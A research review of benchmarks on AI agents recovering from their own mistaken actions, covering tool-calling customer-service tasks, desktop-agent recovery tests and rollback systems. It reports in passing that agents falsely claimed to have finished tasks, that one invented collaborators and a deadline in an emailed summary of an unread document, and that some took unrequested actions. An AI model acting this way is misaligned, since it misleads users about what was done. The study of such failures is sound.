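| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
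| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

This table slightly favors the two OpenAI models because they were not tested on AppWorld, where agents with a plan completed only 18 of 538 recoveries. On the other two groups of tasks alone, Gemma-4-31B's rate of complete recovery with a plan rises from 12% to about 14%, still about half of GPT-6.1-sol's 27%.

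On the 37 customer-service and Berkeley errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% with a plan and completed 54% of recoveries. Six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%, and nine corrected nothing without a plan. Across all three environments, 12 of the 57 fixable errors were not corrected by any model at any level of help. Nine of these were in AppWorld, where agents had particular trouble restoring deleted records, succeeding in two of 60 runs even with a plan. Neither OpenAI model attempted these, so a stronger agent might do better.

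How often agents recover fully after correcting an error depends on the task. In customer service, agents with a plan corrected 54 errors but fully recovered from only 17. Most of the rest counted as correction only. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors but did not achieve the customer's goal in any of those cases. In the Berkeley tasks, agents fully recovered after 37 of 72 corrections and left the other 35 tasks unfinished. In AppWorld, they fully recovered after 18 of 25 corrections, and four of the others came with damage to protected information.

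### Why a notice or a location barely helped

Notifying agents that something was wrong hardly helped them recover, which suggests that not knowing about the error wasn't the main obstacle. Summed over the models, the number of corrected errors changed as follows.

| Tasks | Runs per level | No help | Notice | Location | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company and bank | 455 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 54 |
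| Berkeley | 444 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 72 |
| AppWorld | 538 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 25 |

The plan had a statistically significant effect in all three environments. In customer service, it raised the correction rate by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 14.9).

In customer service, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. The other eleven models corrected none until they had a plan, so GPT-6.1-sol accounts for all of the increase from the notice and the location. Dokme and colleagues suggest that information in the conversation does not by itself change how the agent understands the task or what it does next.

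Another possible reason is that the notice contains no instruction. It only identifies an earlier action as a mistake, so an agent could reasonably conclude that its job is still to finish the customer's request. The plan adds several things at once, including what changed, how to undo it and how to deal with the customer, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. A version that added only "please undo it" to the location would have helped to show whether agents lacked know-how or an instruction.

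Limited help may have made GPT-6.1-sol worse at recovering in the Berkeley tasks. In a repeat of the experiment with three runs per combination, it completed nine of 57 recoveries without help, six with a notice, three with the error's location and 21 with a plan. These numbers are small, and the drop from nine to three could be chance.

Agents that corrected an error usually did so quickly. With a plan, the open-weight models that succeeded took a median of one or two calls to reach their first correction. Most calls went to failed attempts. Counting all runs on the fixable customer-service and Berkeley errors, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per complete recovery and Gemma-4-31B used 27, compared with 391 for Qwen3-235B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B.

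### What agents told the customer

GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%. These figures cover only the 18 fixable customer-service errors, all from the phone company. They combine runs without help with runs where the agent was notified of the error or given its location, so the 74% is not the rate at which GPT-6.1-sol admits errors that nobody has pointed out. The other models rarely told the customer even when they had just read that an earlier action was a mistake.

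With a plan, six models admitted the error in more than 60% of runs, as expected, since the plan covers how to involve the user. Several of them did little else. For example, the small model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none. A customer who hears "I enabled roaming on the wrong line" would reasonably assume that the agent has fixed the mistake or is about to.

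In 26% of gpt-oss-20b's runs and 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's, the agent never corrected the error and made another change to the same phone line. GPT-6.1-sol, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never did this. The experimenters did not judge whether the further changes were mistakes.

GPT-6.1-sol usually repairs an error first and reports it afterwards. When it was given the location of the error, it completed 11 customer-service recoveries, and in ten of them it made the change without asking the customer first. When it was given a plan with instructions to explain the error and ask first, it asked in all 13 of its complete recoveries, which took a median of 15 calls instead of 11.

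This habit matters a great deal if an agent should ask before it touches the account again. On the phone errors, with three runs per combination, GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 of 54 recoveries without help, but only nine count if the customer must be told about the error and agree first. Under that requirement, its recoveries fall from 32 to two when it is given the error's location, and from 44 to 43 when it is given a plan. The model can evidently follow a consent rule when it has one, so a company that wants its agents to ask should probably put that in their instructions.

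### Repairs that did not last and errors that closed at once

With a plan, 13 of the 84 Berkeley runs that corrected the error later undid the correction, as did four of 58 in customer service and one of 26 in AppWorld. Ten of the 13 Berkeley runs used open-weight models, and in all ten the reversal followed actions that the user had not requested. Nine of those ten ended with the error back in place.

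More capable models were not clearly better at keeping corrections in place. In the three-run repeat on the fixable Berkeley errors, GPT-6.1-sol undid six of 48 corrections, GPT-5.5 six of 45 and the ten open-weight models 21 of 171, or 12% to 13% each. Neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-6.1-sol undid any corrections on the phone errors, perhaps because those conversations end soon after the repair, while the scripted Berkeley user may keep making requests.

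For 30 of the 37 Berkeley errors, the experimenters also went through the original run state by state to see how long a repair remained possible. They identified an action as the one that made repair impossible only if they had carried out a repair from the state just before it and proved that none was possible from the state just after it. They found such an action for nine errors, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. One of the nine was the stock order from the watchlist case. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended, and seven were undetermined.

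The researchers did not establish in any of the 30 cases that a fixable error later became unfixable. An agent would have lost nothing by noticing its error late, at least in these simulated programs, where no outsider reacts to a mistake. Only prevention would have helped with the nine errors that became unfixable immediately.

### Whether capability helps

The number of parameters does not predict recovery among the open-weight models. In every environment, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each completed more recoveries with a plan than the much larger Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. The experimenters ran Qwen3-235B in a compressed form, which may have hurt its performance.

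The experimenters ran three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, on the 18 fixable phone errors, three times per error at every level of help. GPT-5.5 was not part of the main study. The table shows each model's results out of 54 runs at each level.

| Model | Task completed, no help | Error corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Error corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
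|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50 | 27 | 20 | 49 | 44 |

GPT-5.5 completed the task in two thirds of its runs but never corrected the error. Seventeen of the 18 errors are actions on the wrong line or another wrong item, so to finish the task the agent generally had to work out which one the customer meant. It had evidence that the earlier action was wrong but left the result in place. A notice did not change this, and when the agent was given the error's location, it corrected one error in 54 runs.

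This is some of the best evidence that completing tasks and cleaning up after errors are different abilities. The results with a plan rise steadily from one model to the next, as one might expect from general progress, while the results without help stay at zero and then jump to 27. The jump suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.1-sol to revisit its earlier actions, although three models from one family can't establish this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as nearly matching its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* mentions improvements in transparency and in handling what users intend, which would fit the high disclosure rate, but nobody has tested whether those improvements caused it.

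GPT-6.1-sol's lead is also limited to conversations with a customer. On the fixable Berkeley errors, it and Gemma-4-31B each completed nine of 57 recoveries without help. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma (42 against 33) but completed fewer recoveries (21 against 28). GPT-5.5 corrected 39 errors but completed only 13 recoveries.

*Recovery-Bench*, an earlier test using command-line tasks, found a similar mismatch. Agents that started from the environments and histories of failed runs performed markedly differently than they did from a fresh start. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly from a fresh start but significantly better when it had to recover.

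### How much of the difficulty is the task itself

An agent that can't do a task from a clean start won't recover from an error and complete it either. The experimenters tested this on 18 of the fixable Berkeley errors with each of the ten open-weight models, a total of 180 combinations. In one extra condition, the plan listed the exact calls that would fix the error, and the agent only had to make them. In another, the harness made those calls and added them to the conversation before the agent continued.

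| Starting point | Error corrected at the end | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start, no error | not applicable | 64 |
| After the error, no help | 4 | 3 |
| After the error, with plan | 48 | 27 |
| After the error, with exact calls | 74 | 33 |
| Harness has already fixed the error | 163 | 83 |

These models completed only 64 of the 180 tasks from a clean start, so a large part of the failures would have happened anyway. The uncorrected error still had a large effect, since agents completed three tasks with it in place and 83 after the harness removed it. The 83 may be higher than the 64 only because the resumed agents had less work left, and the difference is within the margin of error.

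The error was still in place at the end of 106 of the 180 runs, even though the agents had been given the exact calls. I would have expected nearly all of them to succeed. When the harness had already made the repair, agents undid it at least once in 20 runs, and 17 of those ended with the error back.

The banking tasks probably impose a similar limit. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published results on the τ-Knowledge banking tasks are around 25%, and only about 40% when the agent gets the relevant documents directly. The phone errors are a better test of GPT-6.1-sol's ability to recover, since it completed the task in 50 of 54 runs without help.

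### How far the results generalise

The errors with a demonstrated fix are simple and typically involve one field or one effect. The disclosure rates, and most of the evidence that GPT-6.1-sol differs from other models, are based on 18 errors from 14 phone tasks, and 17 of those 18 are the same kind of mistake. Running each of these errors three times reduces the effect of chance in a model's replies but adds no new situations. The harness leaves exactly one known error to repair, so it does not cover real work in which an agent may have taken several further steps based on a mistake before anyone notices. It also misses errors that change no record, such as wrong information given to a customer.

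Five open-weight models also resumed from a separate set of 24 shop and airline errors, which gives a little evidence on other customer-service work. With a plan, they corrected the error in five of the 20 shop runs where the harness could check a specific field, and in none of the 25 such airline runs. Without a plan, they corrected the error in at most two runs at any level of help.

Only one of the twelve models in the main study was close to the frontier when the results came out, so the study offers little evidence on whether current frontier agents generally correct their own mistakes. Both hosted models are OpenAI's, and the experimenters ran GPT-6.1-sol under a name that OpenAI may later assign to a different version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three further Gemini 4 models among that month's releases, and *SecondChance* includes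 none of them.

Most agents also inherited a history that another model had written. An agent may find it easier to notice a stranger's mistake, or it may continue in a direction it would never have chosen. Researchers have a measure for part of this. *Self-Correction Bench* defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

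A value of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model gets the right answer only when the error comes from the user. The text of the error stays the same, and only the label for who wrote it changes.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that whether a model rejects a wrong claim can depend on how the claim's source is labeled. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of cases when it also appeared as a memory. The increase was significant in ten of 12 combinations of model and subject. A further test with Qwen2.5-72B attributed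 part of the gain to the label and part to repeating the claim and setting it apart.

In *SecondChance*, the wrong action stays in the agent's own part of the conversation, whoever made it. If the label matters as much for actions as for arithmetic, an error the agent did not make is harder to notice there than it would be in a transcript attributed to someone else, and the inherited history is a smaller problem than it first appears. This extrapolates from puzzles to tool use. Chen and colleagues also found that models often worked out the right answer without rejecting the wrong claim, which is harmless in arithmetic. GPT-5.5 did something similar with phone lines, but the wrong setting stayed on.

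The label can't reproduce the process that led to the mistake. The ten open-weight models made all 129 errors, so GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol only dealt with errors that other, mostly weaker models had made. Some of these are probably mistakes that GPT-6.1-sol would never make and can therefore easily recognise. With its own mistakes, it would still have the misunderstanding that caused them. Resuming GPT-6.1-sol from errors in its own runs would show whether it is as good at correcting them.

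## Recovery by agents that operate desktops and browsers

The agents in *SecondChance* call functions that return text. A computer-use agent instead looks at a screenshot, moves the mouse or types, and looks at the next screenshot. Some of these agents can also run shell commands, but others work only through the screen, which makes their mistakes harder to see and undo.

### What a screenshot leaves out

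A screenshot shows very little of the files and records behind the screen, so the screen may look normal after an agent has damaged them. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep.

Errors also take a long time to surface. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents and marked the step that caused each failure and the step where it became evident. The median gap was 17 steps. The error became evident during 602 of the runs, and in 60% of those only at the last step. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The mistake surfaced at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. By then it could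 no longer see step 3, because the agents in this study keep only their 20 most recent steps in view.

The usual undo functions may not fix a mistake. Ctrl+Z reverses an edit in a document, but a browser's back button only shows the previous page and doesn't cancel an order or unsend an email. A more thorough method is to reset the whole machine and repeat every correct action up to the mistake. Bang and colleagues point out that this is often impossible on live websites and requires repeating many actions in long tasks.

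### Resuming an agent's own failures

*CUA-Recovery* uses a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, an email account and several shops. Hu and colleagues joined tasks from an existing benchmark, MyPCBench, into workflows in which the result of one task feeds the next, with a median of three tasks in each. They first ran every workflow correctly to record the right value at each stage. When an agent later failed, they compared its run with this record to find the earliest harmful step that the agent never undid. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes before that step, so each history contains one root error.

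The harness then replayed the failed run to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error and let the agent continue, with no warning, for up to 100 more steps. This produced 2,250 starting states from 100 tasks. Each agent resumed from its own failures, whereas in *SecondChance* every model resumed from the same states.

A language model judged awareness by reading the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the restart. It counted the agent as aware if the agent indicated that something had gone wrong earlier, even if it didn't identify the exact error. The rubric score is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met, and full completion means it met all of them. The table gives the lowest and highest value for each agent across the six restart points. The last column shows how often each agent completed the shorter original tasks from a clean start.

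| Agent | Starting states | Aware of the error | Rubric score | Full completion | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 54.9–68.5% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 24.0–48.1% | 0.0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 33.1–41.7% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 16.1–27.1% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 2.1–8.4% | 0.0–1.2% | 9.2% |
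| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 3.4–6.0% | 0.0–0.9% | 5.1% |

The stronger agents completed more tasks after an error, but they were not consistently better at noticing one. OpenCUA-72B, the weakest from a clean start, noticed its errors more often than Kimi-K3 at every restart point. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 were almost equal from a clean start. At every restart point after an error, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem more often than Kimi-K3 but completed fewer tasks. When Claude Opus 4.8 took control five steps after the error, it noticed a problem in 44% of cases but completed no tasks.

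Hu and colleagues also found that, averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs in which the agent had noticed the error passed the final check, compared with 12.2% of runs in which it had not. Agents that noticed the error often left it in place or repaired only some of its consequences. The judge read only the first three passages, so in some of the passing runs classed as unaware, the agent may have noticed the error later. In others, it may have done the step correctly later without commenting on it.

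### How far to trust these figures

Because GPT 5.5 rarely fails, it has only 69 starting states, or about 12 per restart point. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rates of 4.5%, 5.3% and 7.7% are consistent with one success each among 22, 19 and 13 states, respectively. The ranking of the three strongest agents is therefore uncertain.

The effect of a late restart is also uncertain. When the restart moved from 20 to 25 steps after the error, by which point the screenshot of the error had dropped out of view, full completion fell from 25.5% to 18.9% for GPT 5.5 and from 23.1% to 9.1% for Kimi-K3. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents can then see the symptoms but no longer the cause. This is plausible, but a few cases could produce such a drop. Each restart point also covers a different set of failures, because short runs and runs whose errors surfaced early can't be restarted late. Completion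 was highest at 20 steps for all three of the strongest agents, so it doesn't seem to decline steadily as the restart gets later.

The definition of full completion is also unclear. Hu and colleagues define it as success in at least one of three runs, but in one passage they describe it as success in all three. More than 31% of one agent's single runs passed the final check, whether or not the agent had noticed the error, yet no agent's completion rate exceeds 25.5% at any restart point. These figures contradict the first definition unless the check on single runs was more lenient than the judge used for the completion rates. If the stricter definition applies, the table understates how often a single attempt succeeds.

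The rubric score covers the whole run, including work the agent did before the error. GPT 5.5's scores of 55% to 69% are therefore weak evidence of what it achieved after the restart. A second attempt at the same workflows from a clean start would have shown how many of them the agent could do at all. Dokme and colleagues ran such a comparison on the Berkeley tasks.

Many of the errors also don't fit this report's definition of a mistaken action. The root cause was running out of steps in 12.7% of the failures, stopping too early in 10.8%, and an action with no useful effect in 12.6%. These failures, a little over a third of the total, mostly leave nothing to undo. Some other failures can't be undone by any agent. GPT 5.5 wrote a summary of a project document without opening it, invented collaborators and a deadline, and emailed it to a colleague. EvoCUA-32B ordered nine trophies after miscounting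 the ten award categories listed in a document. Hu and colleagues describe both errors as irreversible but did not establish which of the 2,250 starting states still allow the agent to complete the task, so the highest possible completion rate is unknown.

### The same errors for every agent

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, avoid one of these problems by giving every agent the same errors. Their test, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases based on failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 desktop tasks. Human experts located the root cause of each failure and removed unrelated earlier mistakes. The harness replays the run up to 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the root cause and converts the history into the format used by the agent being tested. That agent has 50 steps in total, including the replayed ones.

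A language model judged from the agent's first thought whether the agent had recognised the error. The success columns show how often the agent went on to complete the task.

| Agent | Aware of the error | Success, 0 steps later | Success, 1 step later | Success, 5 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
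| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

Every agent did worse when it took over later, and the success rates of the best ones fell by about 40% within five steps. This decline is clearer than the one in *CUA-Recovery*, and small samples are less of a concern. Bu and colleagues suggest that the environment drifts further from the goal and that the mistaken steps in the history mislead the agent. The first column of success rates is ambiguous, however, because Bu and colleagues describe the starting point both as the state just after the mistaken action and as a history that contains only verified correct steps. If the second description is right, the agents in that column had no error to recover from, and the fall to the next column shows how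 much making the error reduced success.

The two GPT 5.1 rows show that recovery can depend heavily on using the mouse accurately. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that translates a description such as "the Save button" into a position on the screen, more than doubled the success rate but left awareness almost unchanged. GPT 5.1 evidently knew what to do in many cases but could not click in the right place. A model's general strength is a poor predictor of recovery on a desktop if the model lacks this skill.

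Success rates also varied widely by type of error. Agents succeeded in 45.4% of cases with a typing error and 43.1% of those where an agent had picked the wrong button or menu item. The rate was 16.7% when an agent had misunderstood the goal, 12.7% when it had worked on the wrong file, slide or range of cells, and 11.1% when it had failed to recognise that the task was already finished or impossible. The low rate for errors on the wrong target matters because they seem especially likely to leave an unwanted change behind, although this category contains only 40 errors.

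Bu and colleagues work for Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models near the top of the table, and one of these, Qwen3-VL-Plus, also judged awareness. Human raters agreed with its judgements in at least 96% of the 200 cases they checked, so its high score is probably not a result of judging itself. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, as GPT 5.1 is several versions behind those in *CUA-Recovery*.

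### Returning to an earlier state

In both of these tests, success means finishing the task. *Lost in Recovery* instead measures whether an agent can put the computer back as it was. Bang and colleagues recorded an agent doing a task and kept the run only if its actions also succeeded on every replay. They then went back to a step in the middle of the run, let a model take the computer off course, and gave the agent up to 1, 3 or 10 steps to put it back.

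Judging whether the agent has succeeded is difficult, because two computers can show the same screen while a settings file differs. The solution is to replay the rest of the original run from the restored state. Let $s$ be the state the agent should return to, $s'$ the state it reaches, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the actions that originally finished the task from $s$. Write $T(s, a)$ for the state that follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$, $o(s)$ for the screenshot, and $\Phi$ for the task's own check, which returns 1 for success. Recovery requires both

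$$\Phi\big(T(\cdots T(T(s', a_1), a_2) \cdots, a_n)\big) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad o(s') = o(s).$$

The replay can reveal a hidden difference if that difference interferes with the remaining actions. Bang and colleagues had 12 people judge samples of restored states and compared several automatic criteria with their answers. The combined criterion beat a version without the screenshot comparison in 82% of comparisons and a version without the replay in 63%. It beat a plain verdict from GPT-5.4 in only 54%, close to chance, and the human judges agreed with each other only moderately.

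Bang and colleagues tested five models on Ubuntu and Windows tasks. When the agents carried on from the disturbed state, even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, showed limited ability to return to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model, did so in fewer than 1% of cases on average. When the agents were given the earlier screenshot and told to return to that state, success rose by an average of 17.86% (presumably percentage points). The agents' explanations suggest that they rarely tried to return without this instruction.

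The low rates without the instruction probably overstate the problem. An agent that types the wrong word and corrects it while finishing the task has recovered in the ordinary sense, but it may never pass through the exact state the test requires. If it has already done some of the remaining work, replaying the original actions may fail. The result with the instruction is more informative because the agent had been told what the experimenters wanted. Even then, no model restored the earlier state every time.

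Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the small general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B gained most from the instruction. EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose developers trained them further to operate computers, gained much less. Task ability doesn't explain the difference, since EvoCUA-32B completes about 55% of OSWorld tasks and Qwen3.5-9B about 39%. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on runs that move forward to completion weakens the ability to go back. The results fit that explanation, but the models differ in many other ways.

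### Whether going back helps to finish the task

Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, used another model to locate the first wrong step, and let the agent resume from a restored earlier state. Given up to five attempts, the agent succeeded more often when it resumed one step before the error, or from another point partway through the run, than when it started over each time. The advantage was largest with few attempts. This agrees with *SecondChance*, where agents did far better once the harness had removed the error.

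The benefit was small when the agents had to restore the state themselves. The table shows how often each model completed OSWorld tasks with and without a recovery step that the same model carried out. The rates are averages over two runs, with the reported spread.

| Model | Without recovery step | With recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 |
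| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 |

The two models that were better at restoring states gained slightly and the other two lost slightly, but most of these differences could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with three runs, the best version of the recovery step produced a clearer gain, raising Qwen3.5-9B from 39.4% to 44.3%. In that version, the model saw the history only up to the state it had to restore, without the mistaken steps that followed.

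An imperfect restoration can cause new errors when the agent relies on a state that does not exist. In one case, an agent had to align text in a presentation. The restored screen looked almost right, but the mouse pointer was resting on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it at once without first selecting the text. In another case, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open.

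### What people want from a clean-up

Restoring the earlier state is not always the right aim. If an agent posts a confidential file in a public channel, deleting the message restores the channel, but people may already have read it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people which of two clean-up plans they preferred. A language model wrote 775 descriptions of harm caused by an agent, and another prompt produced the plans.

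Twenty people with programming experience first explained their choices in 40 comparisons. From these explanations, Li and colleagues derived eight qualities of a good plan:

- how completely it deals with the harm
- whether it stays focused on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it communicates what happened
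- whether it respects the user's right to decide

They then collected 1,130 rated comparisons. People generally preferred fast, targeted plans, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring. Communication and the user's right to decide mattered more in mental health support and in managing access to accounts, while speed mattered more in city traffic routing. An agent that follows a single rule about whether to ask before a repair will therefore probably annoy some users. This is relevant to Dokme and colleagues' decision not to require consent before a repair.

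However, the two people who rated each of 130 pairs often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in values, but it could also mean that the plans were hard to judge from a written description. Either way, a single score for "good recovery" averages over large disagreements.

The second part of the study, BackBench, has 50 computer tasks that begin in a harmful state that a script sets up. The harms range from exposed personal data to running malicious software. Each task has a limit of 15 or 50 steps. The experimenters tell the agent that harm has occurred, so BackBench does not test whether agents notice it.

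Li and colleagues tested three versions of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain agent starts the clean-up immediately. The other two versions first write ten plans, and either GPT-4.1, applying the eight qualities, or a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons chooses one. People then compared two complete clean-ups at a time. A statistical model converted their choices into ratings $R_i = 1500 + 400 \log_{10} p_i$, where the chance that people prefer version $i$ to version $j$ is $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. The version with the trained model scored 120 points above the plain agent, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons between them. The version with GPT-4.1 scored 75 points above the plain agent, which corresponds to winning 61%.

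Both differences were statistically significant, and they were largest under the 15-step limit, where a bad plan leaves few steps to start again. The agent's first plan was evidently often not the one people would have chosen. The study used only one underlying model, so it can't show whether stronger models clean up better. The ratings are also relative, so the preferred clean-up may still have left much of the harm.

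### Where the four tests agree and what damage they can miss

Hu et al., Bu et al. and Bang et al. all found that good general performance does not reliably predict how an agent behaves after an error. Hu et al. and Bu et al. also found that noticing an error and completing the task afterwards are separate abilities. *Lost in Recovery* suggests that agents restore an earlier state more often when recovery is their explicit task, as it was under the repair plans in *SecondChance*. None of the four tests includes GPT-6.1-sol, the only model in *SecondChance* that often corrected errors without being told how.

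They provide much less information about lasting damage. Dokme and colleagues compared the four and concluded that *CUA-Recovery* and the study of harm recovery account for side effects only partly, and the other two not at all. The table shows what each could miss.

| Study | Starting state | Basis of the score | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own failure | Requirements of the task | Unwanted changes that no requirement mentions |
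| Bu and colleagues | Failures of various agents | Completion of the task | Unwanted changes outside the task |
| Bang and colleagues | A detour from a successful run | Match with the earlier state | Hidden changes that don't affect the remaining steps |
| Li and colleagues | Scripted harm | Which clean-up people prefer | Harm that remains after both clean-ups |

In one *CUA-Recovery* case, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to create five events in a shared web calendar but created them in the computer's own calendar application. An agent that took over and entered the events in the right place would meet the requirements even if it left the stray events in the other calendar, unless a requirement happened to forbid them. Similarly, in a GUI-RobustEval case, an agent saved a system report in the user's home folder instead of on the desktop, and a second attempt could produce the right file without removing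 the first. These leftovers are harmless, but a second restaurant order or a payment to the wrong person would go unnoticed in the same way.

Hu and colleagues already have much of what they would need to count such leftovers. For each workflow, they record every database entry that a correct execution changes, and they use this record to check that the tasks can detect wrong values. If they also compared the record with the databases at the end of each resumed run, any entry that differed would be either a legitimate alternative or damage left by the agent.

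## Adding an undo mechanism, outside help or recovery training

The open-weight models in *SecondChance* did far better once the harness had removed the error, so a model's failure to recover may be partly due to the system around it. Developers can let the agent return to an earlier state, have a second model or a person step in, or train the model on examples of recovery.

### How a rollback system works

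A rollback has to restore both the world the agent acts on and the agent's record of events. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents working on a directory of files. Before each step the model produces, the software saves a checkpoint of the messages the model has in view and a copy of the files. It keeps the copies outside the directory, in its own repository in the version-control system Git, so that they don't mix with the agent's work.

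The agent decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. One extra tool lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what the agent did after each. The agent gives a second tool its choice and a note to its earlier self. The software then ends the current attempt, restores the files and messages, adds the note and continues from that checkpoint. It reads the earlier tool results from its log instead of repeating the calls, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

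Without the note, the restoration would also erase what the agent had learned. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and produce a catalogue of image files without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent without rollback made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals, and it met only nine of the ten requirements. The agent with rollback returned to the point just before the catalogue step, which kept its library repairs and brought back the original files. Its note recorded what the wrong mode had done, and the agent met all ten requirements.

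This design depends on the agent realising that it is stuck. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model. The agent can request a review, and the software also schedules reviews in case the agent doesn't ask. If the reviewer lets the agent carry on, it rates the urgency $\rho$ of the next review from 0 to 1, and that review comes after

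$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. The default limits are 4 and 8, so a doubtful run gets another look after four steps and a promising one after eight.

If the reviewer decides to go back, another call narrows the run down to the stretch that probably contains the cause. The model then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle doesn't yet exist, since going back further would throw away good work. The software keeps a memory outside the checkpoints, so the whole operation is

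$$(s_t, h_t, M) \rightarrow (s_r, h_r, M^+),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $h$ the agent's record, $M$ the memory, $t$ the present step and $r$ the earlier one. The world and the record go back, and the memory gains whatever the failed attempt taught.

The memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because a rollback makes it false. For example, an agent in a simulated house may remember that it found the key in the drawer, but it must not remember that it is holding the key, because the rollback has put the key back.

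### How much rollback helps

Zhuang and colleagues tested their system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each has five to 12 ordered checks. When the agent submits its work, the environment reports the first failed check, and the run ends after five consecutive submissions fail at the same check. The table compares the share of assignments completed under three approaches, averaged over three rounds.

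| Model | Carry on from the current state | Start over with notes | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |

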